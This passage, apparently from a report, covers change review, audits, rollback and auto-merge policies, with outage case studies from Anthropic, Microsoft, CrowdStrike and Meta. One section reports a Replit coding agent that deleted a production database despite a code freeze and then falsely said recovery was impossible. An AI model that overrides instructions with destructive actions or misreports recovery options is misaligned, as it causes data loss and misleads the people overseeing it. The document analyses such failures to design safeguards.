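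A better alert would test the rule directly by flagging any refusal within 30 days of purchase. It would go off at the first affected customer, even if such customers were rare. But an agent that misread the policy when it wrote the function could make the same mistake when writing the alert.

### User reports: three changes to Claude Code

Users notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but each user sees only a small part of the problem. The organisation has to separate their reports from ordinary complaints, which can take a long time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April 2026, describes how three changes in products including Claude Code led to weeks of complaints that Claude had become worse.

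On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Based on its tests, it expected slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits. Users began complaining soon afterwards. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It restored the high default on 7 April, after 34 days, and much of that delay came after the first complaints. There was no bug for a reviewer to find, because the code worked as intended and the mistake was in Anthropic's judgement of what its users preferred.

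The second change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and it was live for 15 days.

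The bug made the program reprocess text it would normally have reused, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. A short canary would not have caught it, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A longer canary might have, if the team had compared the use of stored prompts between the old and new versions.

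The third change was an instruction, added on 16 April, that told Claude to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with it. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It was live for only four days, partly because people were already looking for a fault.

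The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April. By then Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the second, but it did not publish its explanation until 23 April.

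Anthropic also gave the pull requests behind the caching bug to its AI reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the other relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. This supports giving reviewers more context, but Anthropic tested only one known bug, gave no count of false alarms, and offers the review tool to customers. Its other remedies included having more staff use the public version and gradually introducing changes that might make Claude less intelligent.

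### Deferred human review

Open-source projects merged code first and reviewed it later long before AI agents existed. In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (2014), Rigby, German and colleagues studied this practice, which they call commit-then-review, in the Apache web server, Subversion, FreeBSD and KDE projects. Trusted developers could add code immediately, and the core developers were expected to read it afterwards. Any core developer could have a change removed.

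When somebody did respond, the first reply came within 1.9 to 4.0 hours in half of cases, depending on the project, and within 13 hours in three-quarters. Only 2–3% of issues took more than a week to find.

Developers replied to only 8% of commits at Apache and Subversion, 6% at FreeBSD and 3% at KDE. They normally reply only when they have something to add, so silence may mean that someone read the change and approved of it, or that nobody read it. A reply rate of 8% would mean that reviewers read 80% of commits if they object to 10% of those they read, but only 27% if they object to 30%.

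One Apache developer feared that reviewing changes after they were committed would turn into "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues found some evidence against this. In months with more commits, Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD also had more reviews, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. At KDE the correlation was only 0.16, perhaps because some of its many subprojects did not review changes after commit.

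Reviews after the commit also raised fewer issues than reviews before it on all four projects, even when the researchers adjusted for the size of the change, the number of reviewers and the experience of those involved. The reviewers may have been less thorough, or the trusted developers may have written better code.

These results may not carry over to agents. The median author had been with the project for 1.5 to 3.5 years, and the median change was 12 to 35 lines long. Apache's most active reviewers also took part in 72% of its reviews after commit, so if agents doubled the number of changes, this small group would have to do much of the extra reading.

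Kudrjavets and Rastogi's survey found conditional support for merging changes before review, though they report that most projects have since given up the practice. Among respondents in industry, 64% thought that reviewing after the commit could speed up their work, compared with 48% of open-source developers. The researchers recommend this approach where most engineers are experienced and know the product well, but warn that people may get used to committing without asking for a review, even for larger changes.

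Nobody has measured how many deferred reviews take place across the industry, and there is good reason to doubt that all of them do. An author who is waiting to merge will remind the reviewer, but after the merge the author has moved on and the reviewer has newer work to read. Automatic reminders could replace some of the pressure from authors. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite a Microsoft bot that reduced the time to resolve pull requests by 60%, though the developers who opened them were still waiting to merge.

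An organisation that relies on deferred review should track what share of reviews people complete and how long they take. It could also stop accepting unreviewed changes whenever too many reviews are overdue.

### Periodic audits and sampling

Audits examine past changes periodically, and often only a sample of them. With monthly audits, a faulty change is in place for about two weeks on average before the first audit that could examine it.

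If auditors pick 10% of changes at random, they will miss a single bad change 90% of the time. If there are ten bad changes, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. These figures assume that auditors recognise every fault in the changes they read. If they recognise only half of the faults, they will miss the single bad change 95% of the time and all ten about 60% of the time.

Sampling is much better at measuring how well a process works than at finding individual faults. Suppose agents merge 4,000 changes in a month, and auditors read 400 of them and find faults in 8. The estimated fault rate is 2%, and the true rate probably lies between 1% and 4%. That would mean about 80 faulty changes in the month, with about 72 still undetected in the code. The organisation can still use the estimate to decide whether to keep merging these changes without review.

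If the auditors find no faults in a sample of 400 changes, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 30 faulty changes a month out of 4,000.

The sample of changes to audit has to be random, because people who choose what to inspect tend to pick changes that are easy to read or already look suspicious. The sampling rate can still vary with the stakes. A company might audit every change to payments and 5% of the changes to its help pages, as long as it calculates a separate fault rate for each group.

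#### What records does an audit need?

An auditor who finds the refund fault six weeks later has to work out how it happened and which customers it affected. This takes at least four records:

- **Who or what made the change.** For an agent, this includes the model, its version and the person who gave it the task. If one model version misreads dates, the auditor can look for its other changes.
- **The instructions.** If the request said "within 30 days", the agent misread an ambiguous phrase. If it said "fewer than 30 days", the person who asked made the mistake, and a better model would have written the same code.
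- **The checks that ran, and their results.** These show whether a test for day 30 was missing, or whether it failed and somebody overrode it.
- **The version deployed, where and when.** The merge date does not show when customers first received the code. The shop needs the deployment times, and the settings of any feature flags, to find the people it wrongly refused.

The organisation should save these records automatically when the agent makes the change. If an auditor later asks the agent why it wrote "fewer than", a new session will produce a plausible explanation but may have no access to the original reasoning.

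Records of settings and instructions matter as much as records of code. Of the three Claude Code changes, one altered a default setting and another altered a written instruction. Anthropic has since built tools that make changes to Claude's instructions easier to review and audit. When changes overlap, as those did, an investigator also needs to know which version and experiments each user had at the time of a complaint.

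## Which changes can be undone, and how?

To undo a faulty change, the team has to stop the code from running and repair whatever it did while it ran. Stopping the code often takes minutes. Repairing its effects can take days or be impossible, and most rollback tools don't attempt it.

### Five ways to go back

| Mechanism | Usual speed | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off a feature flag | Seconds to a minute | A flag around the faulty code, and an old path that still works |
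| Switching traffic to another installation | Seconds to minutes | A second set of machines already running the old version |
| Redeploying the previous version | Minutes | A saved build of that version, and data it can still read |
| Reverting the code | Minutes to hours | A working pipeline, and no later changes that depend on the faulty one |
| Restoring data from backup | Minutes to days | A recent backup that the fault could not reach |

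Intercom, which makes customer-service software, deploys its main application about 180 times per working day. According to Intercom's *The safety of speed* (2026), its engineers can turn off a feature flag for every customer in under 60 seconds. A revert has to go through the build, tests and deployment like any other change, which takes an average of 12 minutes at Intercom and could take hours at a company with slower tests. Redeploying an earlier version is quicker than reverting because Intercom keeps previous releases on its machines and does not have to rebuild them.

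A team that redeploys the old version still has to revert the change in the repository, or the next deployment will bring the fault back. Intercom therefore blocks further releases when an engineer starts a rollback by hand.

Its system also rolls back automatically to the release that was running 20 minutes earlier if a vital measurement, such as the number of messages customers send, drops just after a deployment. At about 20 deployments an hour, this removes six or seven releases, most of them probably sound. Rolling back this way works only for recent faults, because a fault that was deployed an hour ago and has only now begun to do harm is also in the release from 20 minutes ago.

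Similarly, a flag helps only if engineers added it beforehand. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that adding a flag during an outage requires the deployment the team is trying to avoid. Other changes may also have broken the old code path if nobody has run it for six months.

#### Switching traffic

Some teams keep two complete installations, an arrangement known as *blue-green deployment*. They install the new version on one while the other still runs the old version, then switch users to the new version. Switching back takes seconds, but the team pays for twice as many machines for as long as it keeps both. The two installations usually share a database, so after a switch back, the old code has to work with data that the new code wrote.

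The payments company Stripe releases a new version gradually, first to one machine and then to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic (Stripe, 2024). If measurements look abnormal, the system withdraws the machines running the new code and sends their traffic to machines running an older version known to work. Before the rollout, Stripe uses a mock environment to test whether it can safely install the change and, unlike most teams, whether it can safely undo it.

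On 8 February 2024, a faulty change reached 1% of Stripe's most critical traffic. The incident lasted six minutes, and the three worst-affected customers had 39, 15 and 12 payments fail. Switching traffic away from a faulty change prevents further failures but does not complete payments that have already failed.

#### How often do automatic rollbacks happen?

paddo reports that Stripe deployed its payment interfaces 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments, or 18%. The origin of these numbers is unclear. Neither appears in Stripe (2022), the company's letter about 2021, or in the description of deployment in its letter about 2023. Stripe's *Payments infrastructure for the internet*, its home page in December 2021, gave an average of 16 deployments a day. That makes about 5,840 a year, so the total is plausible for around that time. By early 2024, a single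 core service was being updated about 400 times on a typical day.

Even if the numbers are right, 18% is not a fault rate, because some of the rollbacks may have been false alarms. False alarms are acceptable if a rollback does little harm and a faulty payment system does a lot.

Some evidence suggests that automatic rollback helps. According to TechLogStack's *Slack Cut Deploy-Related Customer Impact by 90% in Eighteen Months*, the messaging company Slack found that its own deployments triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. It moved from manual to automatic rollbacks, among other measures, and cut the hours of customer impact by 90% from their peak. But the first quarter's improvement came from better communication, before any new code was in use, so automatic rollback doesn't account for the whole reduction.

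### Old code does not bring back old data

In September 2026, a change to Microsoft Teams made the service store some messages with attachments in a format that stopped whole channels from loading. Microsoft rolled back the change, according to THERS's *An issue has occurred where posts in specific Microsoft Teams channels cannot* (2026), a notice to users at Japanese universities. The rollback protected new messages, but those already stored still had the wrong format, so Microsoft had to deploy a separate fix to the Teams app before those channels would load.

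If the faulty code has overwritten or deleted data, the team needs a backup. Larger databases take longer to restore. For example, copying 2 terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes nearly three hours if nothing goes wrong. A plain backup also lacks any changes made to the data after the backup. If a shop backs up at 2 a.m. and a fault wipes its orders at 4 p.m., the backup lacks 14 hours of orders.

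Many databases can close this gap by keeping a log of every write. The team restores the nightly backup, then replays the log up to the moment before the fault. This works well for a deletion that somebody notices at once. If the team notices three days later, returning the whole database to that moment would erase three days of valid orders. The team then has to restore the backup to a separate machine and copy back only the damaged records, after checking which of them customers have changed since.

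A live copy of the database on a second machine protects against a broken disk, but it does not replace a backup, because it repeats every write within seconds, including a mistaken deletion. Backups also expire. If a company keeps them for 30 days and finds a fault 40 days after it began, every backup it still has may be damaged.

### How to replace a database column

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples stores each purchase date as text in a column called `purchase_date`. An agent has to replace that column with `purchased_on`, which stores proper dates. The agent writes a single change that creates the new column, converts the old dates, drops the old column and updates the code.

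Most of the shop's orders are British, with the day first in the date, but one in twenty comes from its American site, which puts the month first. The agent's conversion treats every date as British, so an American order from 3 April, stored as "04/03/2026", becomes 4 March. When the customer asks for a refund on 10 April, the shop refuses because the purchase appears to be 37 days old. An American order from 25 December, stored as "12/25/2025", is not a valid British date, so the conversion leaves the date blank.

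The shop notices the refusals and redeploys the previous version. The old code reads `purchase_date`, which no longer exists, so now every refund request fails. The team could recreate the column from the new one, but the dates that became blanks survive only in a backup.

Dropping the column in one step can cause failures even when the conversion is correct. Old and new code run side by side during a deployment, and any old code that reads the dropped column will fail. Intercom, for example, needs about six minutes to update most of its machines.

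#### The staged version

Engineers avoid these problems by adding the new column first and removing the old one last, a method known as *expand and contract*.

| Step | What the team does | How it can retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds `purchased_on`, which starts empty | Drop the new column, which nothing uses yet |
| 2 | Deploys code that writes new dates to both columns but reads only the old one | Redeploy the previous version |
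| 3 | Fills in the new column for existing orders and compares the two | Clear the new column and convert again |
| 4 | Moves readers to the new column, behind a flag | Turn off the flag |
| 5 | Stops writing to the old column | Copy the missing dates back and resume writing |
| 6 | Drops the old column | Restore it from a backup |

The team has to start writing to both columns before it converts the existing orders. Otherwise, any order placed between the two steps would be missing from the new column.

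Counting the blanks in step 3 would probably reveal the problem with the American orders. If nobody counts them, the shop will find out in step 4, when the first customer is wrongly refused a refund. The shop can then turn off the flag, and refunds will work again within a minute because the old column is still complete and up to date. The original text is still there, so the team can correct the conversion and repeat it.

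The change becomes harder to undo at step 5, because new orders then have a date only in the new column. It is therefore worth waiting at step 4 until every program that uses the dates has run, including the quarterly accounts. After step 6, the team must again rely on backups.

Staging turns one change into six and makes the program write everything twice during the transition. A team that loses interest halfway also leaves behind two confusing columns. In return, only the last step destroys anything. The undo term in the earlier cost formula is therefore much smaller for the first five steps, so the team can save its most thorough check for the sixth. A simple script could also reject any pull request that both drops a column and changes the code that reads it.

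The team should rehearse the conversion on a separate copy of the data, because some test environments share databases with production. Intercom's pre-production machines, for example, serve no customers but connect to its production databases, so a migration that went wrong there could damage real records.

The same approach works for moving a whole database. In *Failure Literacy*, huizhou92 describes how Stripe moved very large amounts of data in 2023 and switched traffic to the new location in two seconds or less. Switching back is safe only if the old location keeps receiving new writes.

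### From styling to deleted data

These kinds of change run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Kind of change | What remains after the old code returns | How to make it more reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Styling | Old copies in browsers and caches | Give each version of a file its own name |
| Internal logic | Records and decisions that the faulty code produced | Run old and new code side by side, and use only the old result |
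| Public interfaces | Other companies' programs that rely on the new form | Add a new version and keep the old one running |
| Schema and data changes | Altered or missing records | Work in stages and keep the original values |
| Mobile releases | The faulty version on customers' phones | Include risky code switched off, with the flag on a server |
| Published packages | Copies inside other people's products | Publish a trial version first |
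| Sent messages and payments | The message or payment itself | Send a small batch first, and write the correcting transaction in advance |
| Exposed secrets and deleted data | Strangers who know the secret, or no data at all | Use short-lived keys, and delay permanent deletion |

A change belongs in the row for its worst effect, whatever kind of file it edits. For example, the shop's refund function looks like internal logic, but if a change makes it pay the wrong customers, the shop has to ask them for the money back.

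Running old and new code side by side is one of the best protections for internal logic. Intercom does this with an open-source library called Scientist, which compares the two results while customers see only the old result. The method suits code that only calculates something, because if the new code also sends an email, the customer will get two.

Undoing a change to a public interface can itself do damage. Suppose the shop renames a field in the data it sends to delivery companies, and half of them rewrite their programs to match. Restoring the old name will fix the other companies' programs but break the rewritten ones. If the shop sends both names for a year, both groups' programs will work during that time. Stripe's 2024 letter criticises payment companies for making incompatible changes with little warning, which caused downtime for their customers.

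A company cannot roll back a mobile app, because it cannot remove a version from customers' phones. It can publish a corrected version, but some customers will take weeks to install it. According to paddo, this was the original reason for feature flags. Published packages are similar in that the author can usually withdraw a faulty version from the public registry, but not from products that already include it.

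Sending only some of the messages at first limits the harm from a mistake. If a program has to email 50,000 customers, it can email 500 and wait an hour before sending the rest. If somebody notices a mistake in that hour, it will have reached only 1% of the customers. A second transaction can correct a mistaken payment, but a refund does not cover a customer's loss if their rent payment bounced in the meantime.

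People are most often misled about exposed secrets, because reverting the change seems to remove them completely. If an agent commits a password to a public repository, a revert removes it from the current version of the code, but the password remains in the repository's history, and a stranger may have copied it within minutes. The team has to cancel the password and issue a new one. That prevents further use of the old password, but nobody can take back data that an intruder has already downloaded.

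### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Ordinary rollback tools become less useful the longer a change has been live. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that carry traffic to its Microsoft 365 services. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the rollout took several weeks and nobody saw a problem. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months.

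It contained a defect called lock contention, in which many tasks queue for the same resource. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker ones. Two other things had to happen before it did any harm. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved onto the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, the company's email service. An unrelated problem had also put nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of use.

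On 12 November, as traffic in the United States peaked, servers began to stall. The system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then stalled too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. If traffic is spread evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each remaining server 16% more work, and losing 80% gives each one five times its original work.

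Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said the company's rollback tools, gradual-release controls and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Those tools work best on the latest release. Returning every server to a pre-July version would presumably also have removed three months of other changes. Engineers instead wrote an update that reverted only the affected code.

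Much of the outage was spent finding the cause and repairing the servers. According to the timeline from Microsoft's final report in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers had established within three hours that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic. They took another 12 hours to reverse the change on part of the capacity. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. At first, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. Based on the times in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, the main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

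Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, partly because messages waited in queues. It had extended how long it retried delivery from 24 hours to 48. The queues did not help with the outage's other effects. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations, and cites one estimate of about $7 billion in total losses.

Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause, so the outage is not evidence about the quality of AI-written code. It is relevant to automated changes because a company that merges thousands of them a month will have far more changes to search through when an old one fails.

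#### A recent change, and a broken rollback tool

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had a very different outage in July 2026. Petri's *Microsoft* explains that a bug in a maintenance process removed network routes from more devices than intended. Customers lost connections as soon as the maintenance began. w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* shows that engineers took three hours to trace the problem to the maintenance and 41 minutes to roll it back. Services fully recovered 75 minutes later. Even though the change was recent, rolling it back took less than a sixth of the total time.

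Rollback tools can also fail when a team needs them. In September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's deployment system sent an update to all its customers at once instead of to a test group. Microsoft tried to roll back the update within minutes, but the same defect had corrupted the records that the automatic rollback relied on, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. Engineers had to roll it back by hand, and most customers had trouble signing in for about three hours. A team can reduce this risk by keeping a way to roll back that does not depend on its deployment system.

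### CrowdStrike: the update was gone, but the damage was not

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update contained data for its security software, not new program code, and a bug in the system that checks such data let it through. About 8.5 million computers crashed (Associated Press, *CrowdStrike blames ‘undetected error’ for outage that grounded thousands of flights*, 2024), disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals for days.

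CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But a computer that crashes every time it starts may never run long enough to download a correction. Business Today's *Microsoft outage* (2024) notes that people had to restart affected machines by hand. If one technician needs 15 minutes per computer, 10,000 computers take 2,500 hours of work.

For changes like this, the speed of the rollout matters more than the speed of the rollback. The same is true of any change that can block delivery of its own fix, such as an edit to network settings or to the program that installs updates. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike later promised to stagger its updates and give customers more control over when they install them.

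### An agent that deleted a production database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which makes software development tools. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the application's production database.

It then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to Lemkin's posts in LatestLY (2025). Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but in both accounts Lemkin got the data back. According to Replit's own documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025), a rollback includes database changes.

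Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Either way, if he had believed the agent, the data might have been lost even though a good copy existed. After an accident, someone should therefore check the backups directly rather than rely on the agent that caused it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, worked on its rollback systems, and started building a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is probably the most valuable of these, because an agent without the production password cannot delete the production database even if it ignores an instruction to freeze changes.

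The same reasoning applies to backups. If an agent's account has permission to delete them, one mistaken command can remove both the data and its backups. The team should keep backups under a separate account and regularly practise restoring them, because recovery instructions go out of date. huizhou92 gives the example of an engineer who opens the instructions during a night-time outage and finds that they describe a system the company replaced two years earlier.

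## How do auto-merge policies decide which changes need no human approval?

Organisations disagree about how many changes an auto-merge policy should accept without a person's approval. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes. Guidelines from Debian, a Linux project, and OWASP, a software-security group, require a person to review every pull request, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code.

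Most policies sort changes by how likely they are to do harm. Full automation was still rare when *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined agents' pull requests and found that automation had authorised only 54 merges.

### Rules for dependency updates

Renovate, a bot similar to GitHub's Dependabot, can merge its own pull requests once a project's required tests pass. Its maintainers advise turning this on for updates that people would merge anyway, and leaving it off for updates whose code or release notes they would want to read first.

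A common rule uses the version number. Many packages have three-part version numbers, such as 4.2.1. Developers are supposed to raise the first number for a change that could break programs using the package, the second for a new feature and the third for a fix. One of Renovate's ready-made rules merges updates that raise only the second or third number. It excludes packages whose version begins with 0, because their developers may break compatibility at any time.

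This rule depends on how a package's makers judge their own change. Suppose the shop in the earlier examples uses a date package, and a new version counts days differently. If the makers consider this a fix, they will raise only the third part of the version number, and the bot will treat the update as harmless. Only the shop's own tests could show that refunds on day 30 have stopped working. This is why Renovate, by default, won't merge an update to a project that has no tests.

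The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* tells teams to choose an auto-merge level by how much they trust their automated tests. The "gentle" level merges fixes and similarly minor updates. The "moderate" level, the default since 10 August 2026, also merges updates that add new features. The university's rules require approval from someone other than the author, and its *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests* explains that a second bot supplies it. This bot approves whatever renovatebot has marked for merging, so its approval satisfies the rule but adds no check.

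#### Waiting periods

Version numbers and ordinary tests offer little protection against malicious packages. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish harmful code as a routine fix, and bots that merge at once will install it in thousands of projects. Dependabot now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases this wait on a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which the malicious versions of several popular packages disappeared within hours of publication. Renovate added a three-day wait to its recommended settings for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, according to jvt.me's *Building a more secure npm ecosystem with Mend Renovate* (2025).

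A three-day wait will not stop every such attack. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's examination of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have blocked most of the ten, but a three-day wait might have missed some of those eight.

Waiting also delays genuine fixes. If a new version closes a hole that attackers are already using, the wait gives them three more days to use it. Dependabot's security updates therefore skip the wait, as Classmethod's *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age* notes. Waiting helps with other updates through "independent learning", because security researchers and automatic scanners examine new packages whether or not a particular team installs them.

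The rule also needs a reliable publication date. Renovate warns that a Docker image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) can carry a date set by its publisher, who could backdate the image to avoid the wait.

### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

A change to an organisation's own code has no version number to indicate how much it might break. Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), described by Adams and colleagues in May 2026, instead combines fixed rules, a statistical estimate of risk and an AI review. It has a different route for each source of changes.

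| Source of the change | What must be acceptable beforehand | Share of changes whose risk score is low enough | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | The codemod itself | No limit | No |
| AI-generated codemod | The codemod's settings | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Runbook, a stored prompt for an agent | The runbook's recent record | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
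| Human author | The author's role and experience | Safest 5% | Yes |

These are the usual limits, and each organisation within Meta can set its own. One organisation effectively ignores the risk score for bots and relies on the AI review.

People face a stricter limit than bots, probably because a runbook does one known task, such as removing unused code, while an engineer may be changing anything. Human authors must also belong to a team with an on-call rotation, so that somebody is responsible for responding if the change causes trouble. RADAR excludes some changes whatever their score, including those to open-source code and to code covered by US financial-reporting law.

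#### Track records and daily caps

A runbook qualifies for auto-merge only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no production incidents and engineers seldom reverted or rejected them. It must also have landed a minimum number of changes, though Adams and colleagues do not disclose the number. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore be treated differently if one has a worse record.

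The minimum matters because a short record without reverts or incidents is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. If engineers have reverted none of a runbook's first 50 changes, its true revert rate could still be as high as 6%. Incidents are rarer than reverts, so their absence is even weaker evidence. A runbook that caused one incident in every 10,000 changes would get through 300 changes without an incident 97% of the time.

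Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can land per day, from 10 to 2,000 depending on its record. If an update to the underlying model makes a runbook start deleting code that is still in use, and nobody notices for a day, the cap limits how many changes engineers have to undo. RADAR permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas. It excludes any runbook whose name contains certain words, such as "test", so that agents do not alter the testing system without human oversight.

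#### The risk score

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. According to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, Meta trained a language model on past changes, each labelled 1 if it was risky and 0 if it was not. The score for a new change is the model's probability that the next symbol is a 1. RADAR ranks changes by score, so a limit of "P20" admits the 20% with the lowest scores.

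Meta first used the score to relax *code freezes*, periods such as the holiday shopping season when teams stop changing important code. During one event in 2024, Meta let developers land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact", according to Meta (2025). Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, has worked on a similar model for the same reason. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) proposes using that model to flag risky changes for a person to decide on. RADAR instead uses Meta's score to choose changes that no person needs to read. A risky change that gets a low score is more dangerous with RADAR, because it skips the ordinary review that might have caught it.

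#### AI review and the chance to object

The AI reviewer sorts each part of a change into categories. Safe categories include formatting, comments, added tests and the removal of unused code. If the reviewer finds any sign of risk, such as a logic error, a security flaw or a large structural change, it sends the change to a person. To accept a change, it must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.

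Using several layers of checks is sensible because AI review alone misses a lot. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one large company, and 54% of those who answered the question said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

As described earlier, a change that passes is then delayed to allow time for objections if a bot wrote it, or has its review deferred or waived if an engineer wrote it.

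### Did RADAR make Meta's code safer?

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 (62%). It was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Compared with other changes, the ones RADAR reviewed were reverted at one-third the rate and caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

RADAR selects low-risk changes, so these ratios do not show that automated review is safer than human review. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the other 90% at 0.44 times the average, a 13.5-fold difference before any review. RADAR often uses much stricter limits and also handles only simple kinds of edits, so selection alone might explain a 50-fold difference.

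The ratios also use the number of changes reviewed, not the number landed. About 200,000 of the reviewed changes did not land through RADAR. Some of these presumably went to human reviewers, and others may never have landed, in which case they could not have been reverted. If all the reverts were among the changes that RADAR landed, the revert rate for those changes would be about 54% of the rate for other changes, not 33%.

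According to a footnote in the paper, experts at Meta examined every incident caused by a RADAR-reviewed change and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But they made this judgement in hindsight, and they worked for the company that built RADAR.

A randomised trial would give a better answer. Meta could take changes that RADAR has approved, send a random half to human reviewers and compare the results. By the formula used earlier for canaries, detecting an increase in reverts from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 changes in each group. At its busiest, RADAR approves that many in about three days.

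Meta has already run such a trial on its riskiest changes. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly assigned more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% to either the normal process or one with an additional expert reviewer. With the extra reviewer, developers abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk limit. Processing took only 0.45% longer. The researchers acknowledge that a lower score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. Developers could also clear the warning by adding a plan for safe rollback, such as a feature flag, so Meta accepted reversibility as a partial substitute for review.

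#### The relaxed threshold

Meta later relaxed a RADAR limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues give no earlier rate. They report that safety did not get worse, but the revert and incident ratios they cite cover all 535,290 changes, including those from before Meta relaxed the limit. A rise in faults among the newly admitted changes could be hidden in that total. The revert rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would be more useful, because the decision affected only those changes.

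#### A reduction of 330%

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This cannot be right, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, it would be about 70%. Either would be a large reduction, but they don't say which they mean. They also report a 35% reduction in the median time spent in review.

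#### A less favourable result at Meta

Under another Meta policy, some teams began in spring 2026 to let authors review their own AI-generated changes and land them without a colleague's approval if Meta's system for comparing code with the author's intention raised no concerns. Engineers reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones, according to Maddila and colleagues. Nobody had traced a defect to a self-reviewed change.

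The doubled revert rate is a warning, but weak evidence of harm, because teams chose to take part and the paper doesn't report how many changes were self-reviewed. The rate could come from a single revert among 300 changes. Still, the result shows that changes selected as low-risk are not always reverted less often than the rest.

### Vercel's experiment

Vercel's policy is simpler than Meta's. Google's Gemini, a language model, reads the title, description and edited lines of each pull request and labels it high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes include those that affect authentication (checking who a user is), payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, code reorganisation and features behind a flag that is turned off.

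Vercel's model must quote lines from the change as evidence and give its reasoning before it chooses a risk label. Each assessment costs about 5 cents. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files is high-risk, and a person must review any change to certain protected files. Vercel also had to satisfy its auditors and guard against pull requests written to deceive the model.

The company introduced the policy in three phases:

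1. **Silent labelling.** The model labelled every pull request, but nothing else changed. Engineers spent about three weeks improving its instructions.
2. **Visible labels.** The agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. **Enforcement.** The agent approved low-risk changes. High-risk ones still needed a person.

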